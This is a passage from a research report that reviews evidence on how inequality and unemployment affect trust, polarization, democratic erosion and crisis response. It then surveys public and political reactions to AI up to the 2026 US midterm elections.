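Studies of American states disagree. Gould and Hijzen (2016), in *Growing Apart, Losing Trust?*, followed each state between 1980 and 2010 and controlled for nationwide changes. They measured the gap between high and low wages among workers of the same age, education, industry and occupation. This measure rose by 0.067 between 1980 and 2000, and each rise of 0.1 lowered the share of 20- to 45-year-olds who trust others by about 9 percentage points, which implies a fall of about 6 points. Trust fell by about 14 points over the period among otherwise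 similar people, so inequality would explain 44 percent of the decline.

Malcolm Fairbrother and Isaac Martin reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. They found that people trusted each other less in more unequal states, but that the states where inequality rose most after 1980 did not lose more trust. Among counties, they found no link between trust and either the level of inequality or its rise. Gould and Hijzen's 44 percent is fragile, because their overall measure of inequality became significant only as they added controls, and it had no significant effect on people aged 46 to 65.

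Their result for the bottom of the wage scale is more robust. A wider gap between middle and low earners reduced trust among younger adults whether the analysis included few controls or many, while a wider gap between high and middle earners did not. Gustavsson and Jordahl (2006), in *Inequality and Trust in Sweden*, also found that differences in the bottom half of the income scale harmed trust the most. They followed the same people over several years, used an instrumental variable, and measured income after taxes and benefits. Supporting the poorest may therefore protect trust better than taxing the richest, unless the tax pays for that support.

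Gould and Hijzen also found that a higher wage premium for graduates did not reduce trust. They suggest that people accept inequality that comes from education and career choices, but resent inequality between people who seem alike. AI could easily produce the second kind. For example, one firm might give an accountant AI tools and a raise while another firm replaces her former classmate with AI.

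Studies that follow countries for a few decades may miss effects that take a generation. Rothstein and Uslaner found that a country's inequality in 1963 predicted its later trust at least as well as its inequality in 1996 did. This could be because inequality wears trust down slowly, or because some lasting national trait affects both inequality and trust.

### Trust in institutions

Parliaments and courts matter more directly to governing AI, but the evidence that inequality lowers trust in them is weaker. *Does inequality erode political trust?* (2023) examines trust in parliaments, parties and politicians among some 340,000 people in 28 European democracies between 2002 and 2018. In every survey round, people in the more unequal countries trusted these institutions less. Within countries, however, trust clearly fell as inequality rose in only 12 of the 28. In the other 16, the relationship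 was very weak or trust rose with inequality.

With income per head held constant, a one-point rise in a country's Gini lowered trust by 0.04 points on a 0-to-10 scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trust did fall as inequality rose in countries about as rich as Romania, but not in countries as rich as Norway. This is the reverse of what Gangl and colleagues found for social trust, so neither study alone is a sound basis for predicting which countries inequality will hurt most. The European data also allowed only a weak test, because the average country's highest and lowest Gini in those 16 years were only 2 points apart.

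Palmisano studied 82 countries between 1981 and 2021 and found more trust in institutions where total inequality was higher. Trust was lower where the gaps between the poor, the middle class and the rich were wide, but higher where the gaps within each of these groups were wide. A Gini coefficient combines both kinds of gap, which may be one reason why studies that rely on it disagree.

A rise in unemployment has a clearer effect on institutional trust. Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, studied European regions after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment across the EU rose from 7 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2013, but the rise was very uneven. After the crisis, unemployment was 6 or 7 percent in parts of northern Italy and above 20 percent in parts of the south. Algan and colleagues used each region's earlier dependence on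 construction as an instrument for its later unemployment, because building had boomed before the crisis and collapsed during it. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the vote for anti-establishment parties by 2 to 4 percentage points. The rise in unemployment mattered more than its level, so regions that had always had high unemployment reacted less than those that had recently lost jobs.

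Algan and colleagues found that a five-point rise in unemployment was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in trust in national parliaments, even after allowing for different trends in northern, southern, eastern and central Europe. The fall was larger among people without a degree. Trust in the police and the United Nations hardly changed, and changes in trust in other people were small and inconsistent. People seem to have blamed the politicians in charge of the economy without concluding that their neighbours were dishonest. The crisis itself also increased their distrust, which supports the objection to Inglehart and Norris's use of mistrust as a cultural measure.

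Algan and colleagues' results for the British referendum on EU membership show a limit of their method. Using the instrument, they estimate that each extra point of unemployment added 12 to 17 points to the Leave vote. That is implausibly large, and it suggests that places with many builders also favoured leaving for other reasons. Without the instrument, the estimate is 4 to 5.5 points.

These results concern *a*, since Algan and colleagues did not test whether unemployment did more damage in unequal regions. The results suggest that AI would reduce trust in parliaments fairly quickly if it put many people out of work. Inequality appears to act more slowly, and mostly on people's trust in each other.

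### Polarization

The idea that inequality divides electorates owes much to *Polarized America* (2006), by the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. They placed members of Congress on a left-right scale by their votes and found that the distance between the two parties had moved closely with income inequality since the Second World War. Both were low in the 1950s and 1960s and have risen since the 1970s. The three researchers argue that inequality and polarization increase each other. As incomes diverge, rich and poor voters sort into different parties. The parties then block each other's bills, so Congress fails to update policies such as the minimum wage, and incomes diverge further.

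This loop is a form of ideological polarization, and it would directly slow the writing of rules for AI. But the fact that inequality and polarization rose together nationally is weak evidence that one caused the other. Immigration also rose over the same period and unions declined, and either could explain polarization about as well as inequality does. Autor and colleagues therefore compared places within the United States.

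A comparison of 12 rich countries over about four decades suggests that rising inequality does not generally make partisans dislike each other more. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that affective polarization, or dislike of rival parties, grew fastest in the United States. It fell in half of the countries, including Britain, Sweden and Germany, although incomes became more unequal in all three.

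Gidron, Adams and Horne (2020), in *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective*, compared the United States with 19 other Western countries over 25 years. Americans' dislike of the other party has grown faster since the mid-1990s than partisan dislike in most of these countries, but its level is not unusual. Gidron and colleagues also found that partisan dislike is more intense when unemployment and inequality are high. They treat unemployment and inequality as separate influences (*a* and *b*) and do not show that unemployment divides unequal countries more than equal ones.

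Gidron and colleagues' finding and the trends that Boxell and colleagues describe can both be right if unequal countries tend to have hostile parties for reasons that rarely change. For example, Britain and the United States elect one legislator per district, which favours two large opposing parties and may also lead to less redistribution than proportional representation. If so, narrowing the income gap without changing the electoral system would probably not reduce hostility between parties.

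### Democratic erosion

Democratic erosion occurs when an elected leader weakens the courts, legislature, press or election officials that could hold him to account. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes studied 92 countries that were democracies between 1995 and 2020. They identified erosion from expert ratings collected by V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world. They counted a country as eroding if two ratings fell markedly within five years, one for the checks imposed by courts and legislatures and one for the checks imposed by voters and civil society, and if the leader's own grab for power caused the decline. By this standard, they found 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

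Each observation in the data is one country in one year, and there are 1,922 of them. The simplest model uses only a country's after-tax Gini to predict whether it is eroding in a given year. It is a logit, a formula that converts a score into a probability:

*score = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini*

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score gives the odds of erosion. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

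| | Gini (2017) | Score | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | −3.17 | 0.042 | 4.0% |
| United States | 38.4 | −2.36 | 0.094 | 8.6% |

Rau and Stokes give 8.4 percent for the United States because they used unrounded coefficients. They give 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, a figure that implies a Gini of about 62. Each extra Gini point multiplies the odds by 1.07, so 10 points nearly double them.

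These figures are the chance that a country is in a spell of erosion in a given year, not the chance that one will begin. Since spells last for years, the 1,922 observations contain much less information than the same number of independent ones would. The result depends mainly on what distinguishes 22 countries from the other 70. Rau and Stokes allow for this by treating all the years of one country as related, and the link remains statistically significant.

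They also tested rival explanations. Polarization strongly predicted erosion, and inequality probably has part of its effect through polarization, since leaders can exploit the grievances of people who feel left behind. But inequality still predicted erosion when they held polarization constant. A model that uses polarization and the year assigns a higher risk to a random eroding country-year than to a random stable one 83 percent of the time. Adding the Gini raises this to 88 percent. The estimate for polarization may be too high, because V-Dem's experts rate both polarization and the institutions that define erosion, but not the Gini. An expert alarmed by a leader may rate the country worse on both.

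State capacity had no clear effect on democratic erosion, although the institutional view would expect it to matter. Rau and Stokes measured it with ratings of bureaucratic quality, which they warn are crude. In some of their simpler models, democracies with better bureaucracies were less likely to erode. The result is therefore weak evidence against the institutional view, especially as that view also emphasizes parties, unions and welfare systems. Old democracies were no less likely to erode than new ones, although age used to protect democracies well against military coups.

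Most of this evidence comes from comparing countries, but Rau and Stokes also ran their model with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, and inequality remained significant. That is the most valuable test in their paper for a government considering whether to reduce inequality. It uses less data than the main result, because a logit with fixed effects drops countries where democracy never eroded, leaving only the 22 where it did. Rau and Stokes think reverse causation is an unlikely explanation, because incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both of whom eroded democracy, and this would weaken the link between inequality and erosion.

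Other research that follows countries over time finds much less evidence that inequality harms democracy. The blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?* describes a 2015 study that found very little evidence that income inequality affects the level of democracy, and a 2025 working paper that found no discernible net effect. The post also reports new regressions with country fixed effects, using the income shares of the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent and the wealth share of the top 1 percent. The results were mixed, and even the statistically significant effects were tiny. There was some sign of harm when the top 1 percent took more than 15 or 20 percent of income, but it disappeared when the regressions used inequality from five years earlier. The post criticizes Rau and Stokes for using few controls and offering only a correlation, but does not mention their fixed-effects test.

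Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. The blog's regressions predict a country's democracy score, while Rau and Stokes predict whether its leader is dismantling checks on his power. Suppose inequality raises the chance of erosion from 4 to 8 percent, and a spell of erosion lowers a country's score by 20 points out of 100. The average score then falls by 4 percent of 20, or 0.8 points. A study of scores might well miss so small an effect, even though the risk of erosion had doubled.

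Wealth inequality may matter more than income inequality. In Rau and Stokes's data, it predicted democratic erosion slightly better, and the best predictor was the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent. Schechtl (2025) tested the relationship across the 50 US states, which share a federal constitution and national media. He compared each state's wealth inequality with its score on the State Democracy Index, using fixed effects to control for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. Democratic performance fell where wealth inequality rose, and the association was strongest for the wealth shares of the top 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

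Schechtl also found that Republican gains in state legislatures were associated with democratic decline in states where wealth inequality was rising. This resembles amplification, since the effect of a political change depended on an economic condition. But the condition was rising inequality, not its pre-existing level, and the change was in party control, not an economic shock. A third factor could also explain the pattern, for example if wealthy donors moved to states whose legislatures were already changing the election rules in their favour.

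His result is especially relevant to AI because the companies that grow rich from AI can choose which states to fund campaigns in. But the result comes from a single country, and the blog's cross-country regressions found no significant effect of wealth inequality on democracy, even when they compared countries directly.

### What narrowing the gap would achieve

Within-country evidence that inequality has an effect is strongest for social trust. Most studies find this effect after controlling for economic growth, and the bottom of the income scale seems to matter most. An effect on institutional trust is doubtful except in poorer countries. An effect on polarization conflicts with the trends in several countries, and findings on democratic erosion depend on the measure and method.

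Even if all these links are causal, a government could achieve little quickly by reducing inequality. Slovakia cut its Gini by 3.7 points in the 14 years from 2004 to 2018, one of the larger reductions in Europe. Gangl and colleagues' estimates imply that a cut of that size would raise the share of people who trust others by 2 to 3 percentage points. Rau and Stokes's formula implies that it would lower the yearly risk of democratic erosion in a country as unequal as the United States from 8.6 to about 6.9 percent. Both gains are worth having, but the gain in trust is small compared with the gap of about 50 points between Norway and Brazil.

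A country that expects transformative AI sooner than that could probably achieve more by keeping people in work during the transition. In Algan and colleagues' data, a one-point rise in unemployment increased the vote for anti-establishment parties by more than Slovakia's 14-year reduction in inequality would increase social trust.

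## Whether distrust and inequality weaken a government's ability to act

Distrust matters for governing only if it changes what a society manages to do. Researchers can test whether it does by simulating small emergencies in a laboratory and by comparing how countries fared in a pandemic or an earthquake.

### Paying together to avert a loss

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in anonymous groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they had a 50 percent chance of losing it all.

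The computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it paid in €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups, it paid in €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three. Every group therefore had €36 in the account when players began choosing for themselves, but in the unequal groups three players still had €40 and three had €28. In half of the groups, players could also make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay, after the third and seventh rounds.

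The table shows how many groups reached €120.

| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Unequal groups faced a harder bargain. If all six players pay €2 in each of the seven free rounds, the account reaches the €120 target, and each rich player ends with €26 and each poor player with €14. If nobody pays, an even chance of losing everything leaves a rich player with €20 on average and a poor one with €14. Equal payments therefore leave rich players better off than gambling, but poor players average the same either way. The group can also reach the target if each rich player pays €20 and each poor player €8, which leaves everyone with €20.

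Suppose everyone has paid €2 in every free round and one round remains. The account holds €108, which is €12 short of the target. Each rich player has €28 left and each poor player has €16. One rich player pays nothing and four others pay €2 each, which brings the account to €116. The last player, who is poor, can make up the shortfall by paying €4. She would then keep €12, while the rich player who paid nothing would keep €28. If she pays nothing, she has an even chance of keeping her €16, worth €8 on average. Paying would leave her €4 better off on average, but she may well refuse because it seems unfair. She also has to choose before she sees what the rich player has done.

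Poor players generally did not make up for rich ones who held back. In the unequal groups that failed, rich players paid an average of €12.83 over the whole game, and poor players €18.17. In the unequal groups that succeeded, both paid about €20. Ninety percent of the poor players, but only 62 percent of the rich ones, agreed that the rich should pay more in the free rounds.

Without announcements, the unequal groups that failed were still willing to contribute, collecting €95.50 on average compared with €70 in the equal groups that failed. Many of the failing equal groups had in effect chosen early to gamble and saved their money. The unequal groups kept paying until late in the game and still fell short, which was worse than either saving their money or reaching the target.

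Announcements helped because players mostly kept their word. Unequal groups pledged an average of €71 for the seven free rounds and paid €72. Rich players who paid generously in the first free round also helped, probably by showing the others they were willing to pay more of the cost.

Tavoni and colleagues assigned players to groups at random, so culture or national wealth cannot explain the differences. But they had only ten groups of each kind. If inequality made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as five successes against two, in the same direction, about 17 percent of the time. Earlier experiments with similar games had produced conflicting results on whether unequal starting sums do harm.

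A much larger experiment supports the finding, with a qualification. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, recruited more than 1,600 people, most of whom played in pairs. In one version, each pair received a total of 48 coins a round, and each player earned a reward of 20 if the pair paid in at least 24. Pairs who received 36 and 12 coins reached the target less often than pairs who received 24 each, especially in the first few rounds. The unequal pairs had two plausible ways to split the payment fairly. Each player could pay 12, which would take everything the poorer player had, or each could pay half of their coins, which would be 18 and 6.

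Another version had no target, and every coin paid in earned something for both players. Here inequality sometimes helped, and pairs earned the most when the richer player's coins were also the more productive ones. So inequality seems to do the most harm when a society must reach a fixed minimum together and can divide the contributions in several ways. A rule that all leading AI developers must submit to testing fits this description if one untested system could cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Retraining is closer to the version without a target, since each extra course helps someone.

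Every group in Tavoni's experiment faced the same threat, so the experiment measures *b* and *c* from the general equation together. It cannot show whether inequality would matter more under a larger threat.

### COVID-19 and trust

In early 2020 nearly every government faced the same new virus. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared infections in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions a government could not quickly change, such as the seasons, altitude, population density and national income. They then tested, one at a time, whether 28 features of the countries were associated with the adjusted rates.

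During the pandemic, infections were lower where people trusted each other and the government, and where there was less corruption. Experts' pre-pandemic scores of countries' preparedness did not predict infections. Neither did the Gini coefficient or ratings of government effectiveness, democracy or populist leadership. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly on preparedness but had low adjusted rates of infection and death.

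If these links are causal, raising trust in other people to at least the Danish level everywhere would have prevented about 40 percent of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent. In middle- and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get, more trusting populations also had higher vaccination rates. But trust had no link to the share of infected people who died, which depended mostly on the age of the population. Trust seems to have helped where governments needed the public's cooperation, such as in staying at home or accepting a vaccine, but not in hospital care.

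The test of the Gini coefficient could easily have missed an effect of inequality that works through trust, so its result counts less against the inequality view than it appears to. Bollyky and colleagues found that distrust of other people was closely correlated with income inequality. In a hypothetical example, the correlation between inequality and distrust is 0.6, the correlation between distrust and infections is 0.4, and inequality affects infections only by lowering trust. The correlation between inequality and infections is then 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. With 150 countries, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 0.3 percent of the time. Bollyky and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.18 percent because testing 28 features is likely to turn up some links by luck. They would therefore have reported no significant link, even though inequality was the original cause.

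Bollyky and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they could not explain most of the variation in infections. The survey answers on trust date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic had begun, when a government that handled it badly might already have lost their trust. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete records of infections and deaths, which would make preparation look less useful than it was. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but their correction relies on a model.

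### Earthquakes and building codes

An earthquake leaves no time to write new rules, so the number of deaths depends heavily on what a society did beforehand. Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005), in *Earthquake fatalities*, studied 269 large earthquakes between 1960 and 2002. Allowing for magnitude, depth and distance from population centres, they found that more people died in poorer countries and in more unequal ones.

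Their explanation resembles the laboratory game, except that the rich can protect themselves without paying for anyone else. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, and it costs €1,000 to strengthen each one. The 800 poor households can afford €500 each, which raises €400,000. The 200 rich households would have to pay €3,000 each to cover the rest, or they could strengthen only their own houses for €1,000 each and oppose the plan. If they chose the second option, they would be safe, but the poor households could not afford to strengthen their houses. A wealthy family could likewise pay for its own protection against some harms from AI, such as fraud or the loss of a career, and so have less reason to support a public scheme.

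Earthquakes strike regardless of politics, and the deaths cannot have caused the inequality that preceded them, but something else may have caused both. For example, corrupt countries also suffer more earthquake deaths, and corruption may both widen the income gap and let builders ignore the rules. PreventionWeb's *The wider the gap between rich and poor* describes a similar pattern for 573 major floods in 67 middle- and high-income countries between 1990 and 2018. That link persists after allowing for income per head and the number of people in the flooded regions, but a third factor such as corruption could also explain it.

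Although earthquakes vary in size, this research does not isolate *c*, because Anbarci and colleagues used a type of model that, in its standard form, multiplies the effects of its variables together. If inequality raises deaths by a fifth, it adds 2 deaths to an earthquake that would have killed 10 people and 200 to one that would have killed 1,000. This growth in harm with the size of the shock is built into the formula, as it is in Rodrik's formula for growth.

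### Whose wishes policy follows

The rich households in the example need enough influence to block the plan. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page examined how much influence different groups have in the United States. They took 1,779 policy proposals on which pollsters had surveyed the public between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Holding the other groups' wishes constant, they found that affluent citizens and business groups had a substantial effect on adoption, while average citizens had little or none.

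Critics pointed out that the middle class and the rich usually want the same policies. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the 1,779 proposals and found that the two groups disagreed on only 185. The rich got their way on 53 percent of these and the middle class on 47 percent, so the rich do not appear to dominate. Gilens and Page replied on Election Law Blog, standing by their conclusion that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" on policy.

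The rich and the middle class can get their way almost equally often without having almost equal influence, because most proposals fail whatever anyone wants. Suppose the two groups disagree on 200 proposals, with the rich favouring 100 and the middle class favouring the other 100. Congress ignores the middle class completely and passes 35 of the proposals the rich favour and 25 of those they oppose. The rich get their way 110 times (35 proposals that pass and 75 that fail), or 55 percent of the time. The middle class gets its way the other 45 percent of the time without any influence. But the influence of the rich can also be modest, since here their support raises a proposal's chance of passing by only 10 percentage points.

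German policy also followed the opinions of the rich, although Germany has more equal incomes than the United States and funds its election campaigns quite differently. *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich*, by Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, used more than 800 survey questions asked between 1980 and 2013 and found that policy had no link, or even a negative one, to the opinions of the poor. This suggests that high inequality and expensive campaigns do not fully explain the bias. A left-wing government did not necessarily help. Elsässer and colleagues note that the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a series of welfare cuts that the lower social classes strongly opposed.

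Researchers have since found a similar bias toward affluent citizens in the Netherlands and Norway. These findings suggest that a government could lower its Gini coefficient to the German level and still pay little attention to poor citizens when it writes rules for AI. Inequality may also do harm, because the bias could be larger in the United States than in Germany. A legislature that follows affluent citizens might still act promptly on AI if those citizens are worried about it.

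### Whether trust follows from good government

People may trust a government because it is honest and competent. If so, high trust in the COVID-19 data could just be a sign that a country is well run, and a campaign to raise trust would not help a badly run one. The link between low corruption and low infections fits this objection, as does the fall in trust in parliaments after the 2008 financial crisis.

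But if trust only reflected the quality of government, direct ratings of that quality should predict infections at least as well as trust. They did not, although corruption did, and the ratings are crude. The strongest predictor was trust in other people, which depends less on a government's recent performance than trust in the government does.

The 2013 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa suggests that trust can also help by itself. According to Bollyky and colleagues, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to check on households every day. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams made people more willing to take part in vaccine trials. Neither country had first built an honest or well-funded civil service. These accounts describe single campaigns, so they cannot show how much of the success came from trust, but they suggest that a weak state can win cooperation in a crisis.

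Trust and a government's ability to act probably influence each other. A regulator that catches an unsafe AI system earns trust, which makes people more likely to follow its next instruction. A country with little trust in its government should therefore begin with a few rules that officials can enforce visibly and fairly.

### China and Singapore

Another objection is that unequal societies may find it easier to act, because a small elite can agree faster than a broad public. A laboratory experiment by Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues provides some support. Groups had to choose one of several projects and pay for it together, and they tended to choose the one their wealthiest member preferred. Nobody could bribe or mislead anyone, but that project seems to have been the obvious one to settle on. The richer members then paid most of the cost, unlike the rich households in the earthquake example.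 Inequality may therefore help a group reach a decision, but bias that decision toward what its richest members want.

China is the hardest case for the view that inequality weakens a government's ability to act. The richest tenth of Chinese people receive about 43 percent of national income, according to the World Inequality Lab figures in the Daily Mirror's *Natural disasters and economic inequality*. Yet Bollyky and colleagues estimate that China had 1 COVID-19 infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, the lowest rate in the world, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. India, where the richest tenth receive about 58 percent, had high rates of infection and death. Inequality evidently does not prevent a state with a strong administration from acting quickly and enforcing its decisions.

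The Chinese government was worse at correcting mistakes than at acting quickly. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. The authorities confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. They moved fast once they had accepted the problem, but they had already lost weeks, partly because officials had silenced people who reported it.

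The same weakness reappeared at the end of the pandemic. By 2022 the virus spread so easily that lockdowns could barely contain it, but the government kept them until protests broke out in several cities that November. It then dropped most controls within weeks, when only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. By some outside estimates, more than a million people died over the next two months. The policy had worked for two years, but it failed because the government could not adjust it gradually and had not prepared an alternative before the public stopped accepting it.

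Singapore's government acted quickly against Covid-19, and most of the public accepted its decisions. The country's official Gini coefficient, which counts only income from work, was about 38 after taxes and benefits in 2022, close to the American level. But most Singaporeans express confidence in their government, and Singapore had the lowest death rate among infected people in Bollyky and colleagues' data, about 0.5 per 1,000 compared with 3.4 worldwide.

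Singapore also corrected some mistakes in public. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could use data from the national contact-tracing system in criminal investigations, although the government had promised to use it only for tracing. After an outcry, parliament passed a law the next month limiting police use to a short list of serious crimes. A government that used AI to monitor benefit fraud could easily face the same problem.

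Singapore's income gap may also matter less because about four fifths of residents live in flats that the government built. Most own their flats, so few have nothing to fall back on. This fits the Brazilian evidence that having no property matters more than having a low income. Singapore's worst failure came in 2020, when the virus spread through the crowded dormitories that housed some 320,000 migrant workers, who did not share in these arrangements. By December nearly half of them had been infected. The workers could not vote, and the government had paid too little attention to their living conditions.

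## How the politics of AI compares so far

Voters turned against Chinese imports and industrial robots after people had lost jobs to them, but opposition to AI has come first. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), yet in the same month voters in dozens of American towns turned against data centres. Because AI has not yet caused a large loss of jobs, nobody can estimate *a* for it, let alone *c*. But the past two years show how voters, parties and legislatures behave while they expect a shock.

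### Opposition before the layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month in total. By comparison, the China trade shock eliminated some 18,000 to 24,000 American factory jobs a month between 2000 and 2007.

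Goldman's count depends on what companies choose to say. A firm that hired too many people may blame AI because that is more flattering. The count can also miss firms that stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, which is roughly how German factories adjusted to robots. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so the AI boom may have added more jobs than it has visibly removed.

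AI is unpopular nonetheless. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire cites a poll in which 46 percent of voters viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. When he wrote, AI was not yet on Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to Americans, but he expects it to dominate the 2028 presidential election. Economic worries are only part of the reason. GZERO Media (2026) describes a 2026 poll of advanced and emerging economies in which people feared job losses, but also criminal misuse of AI and loss of human control over it. People had no such fears about Chinese furniture, so opposition to AI can grow even without job losses.

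AI's unpopularity does not always lead people to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About two thirds expected AI to reduce employment, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. About 43 percent said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent did.

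Battiston and colleagues also first showed some people an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic version raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The other two made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and support for the more extreme petitions fell. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians kept quiet about AI because they had little to gain from raising it. That explanation was reasonable in 2024, but by 2026 data centres had given people a local issue to vote on.

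### Who is exposed

AI can do much of the work of educated people. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks 5,784 workers from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey by how exposed their jobs are to AI, using scores from nine raters. Graduates rank about 25 percentile points above workers whose highest qualification is at secondary level, who rank 12 points above people with less schooling. Robots, by contrast, mainly threatened men who left school early. A high score means that AI can do many of a job's tasks, so the worker may lose her job or become more productive.

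Graduates vote more often than other people, and research has found that governments in several countries respond mostly to affluent citizens. A legislature may therefore act sooner for accountants who lose work to AI than Congress did for furniture workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports. But Chinese imports changed who sat in Congress largely through competitive districts. American office workers cluster in large cities, which mostly elect Democrats by wide margins, so their job losses may change fewer seats.

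AI has displaced too few people so far for researchers to relate local job losses to election results, as Autor and colleagues did for imports, so they use survey experiments instead. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians descriptions of economic change that varied at random in features such as the effect on jobs and prices. They conclude that attitudes to AI and globalization have common foundations, so a backlash against AI could resemble the one against trade.

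Two other experiments, which Battiston and colleagues cite, point to differences. In one, candidates who promised to protect workers gained fewer votes when the threat to jobs was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. This fits the earlier evidence that people hurt by machines often direct their anger at foreigners, since offshoring gives them foreigners to blame and AI may not. In the other, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos raised support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

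If that result holds outside a survey, people exposed to AI will ask governments to slow it down before they ask for compensation. In Jacobs's four-country survey, people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics.

### Where the parties stand

On 15 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the most prominent socialist in the US Senate, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the organiser was the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose principles for AI include keeping humans in charge of it. Both men attacked the AI billionaires for moving too fast, but they disagreed about the remedy. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Congress to legislate,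 while Bannon thought that would take too long and wanted Trump to act alone. Trump himself wanted to accelerate AI, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*.

American voters also share worries about AI but differ on remedies. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, probably in large part because Republicans held the White House.

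Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on the economy. Many believed that AI harms consumers and replaces workers' skills. They preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports a warning that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. The present agreement between left and right may therefore not last once politicians have to choose a policy.

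Outside the United States, radical-right parties, which gained most politically from robots, have not taken up the cause of workers threatened by AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model, which they checked against human coders, to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work among 1.5 million given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Radical-right speakers mostly described AI as an opportunity, much as conservatives and liberals did. Among radical-left speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten called AI a threat to work.

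Speakers rarely proposed compensation. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 percent were investment in AI or help with adopting it, 21.8 percent were regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent were training, and 2.3 percent were income support, redistribution or shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg think this may be because the people who have lost from AI are still too few to organise. The subject is also new. By their figures, speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6 percent in early 2026.

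In Chueri and Törnberg's country profiles, the way speakers describe AI does not follow inequality. Speakers in Chile and Belgium were among the most likely to call AI a threat, although Chile is one of the most unequal members of the OECD and Belgium one of the most equal. Speakers in the United States and Germany leaned strongly towards calling it an opportunity. Some of these profiles rest on only a few dozen speeches, so the evidence is enough to rule out a very strong link with inequality but not a moderate one.

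### The 2026 midterm elections

Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including 5 complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that supported data centres. Bonatesta lists 21 of the 41 contests in Ohio, which Trump won by 11 points in 2024. Local voters in Kansas and Florida also favoured limits, as did those in Maine, Illinois and California.

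These towns are not a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding. Even so, a 40-to-1 result across towns with such different politics is hard to attribute to one party.

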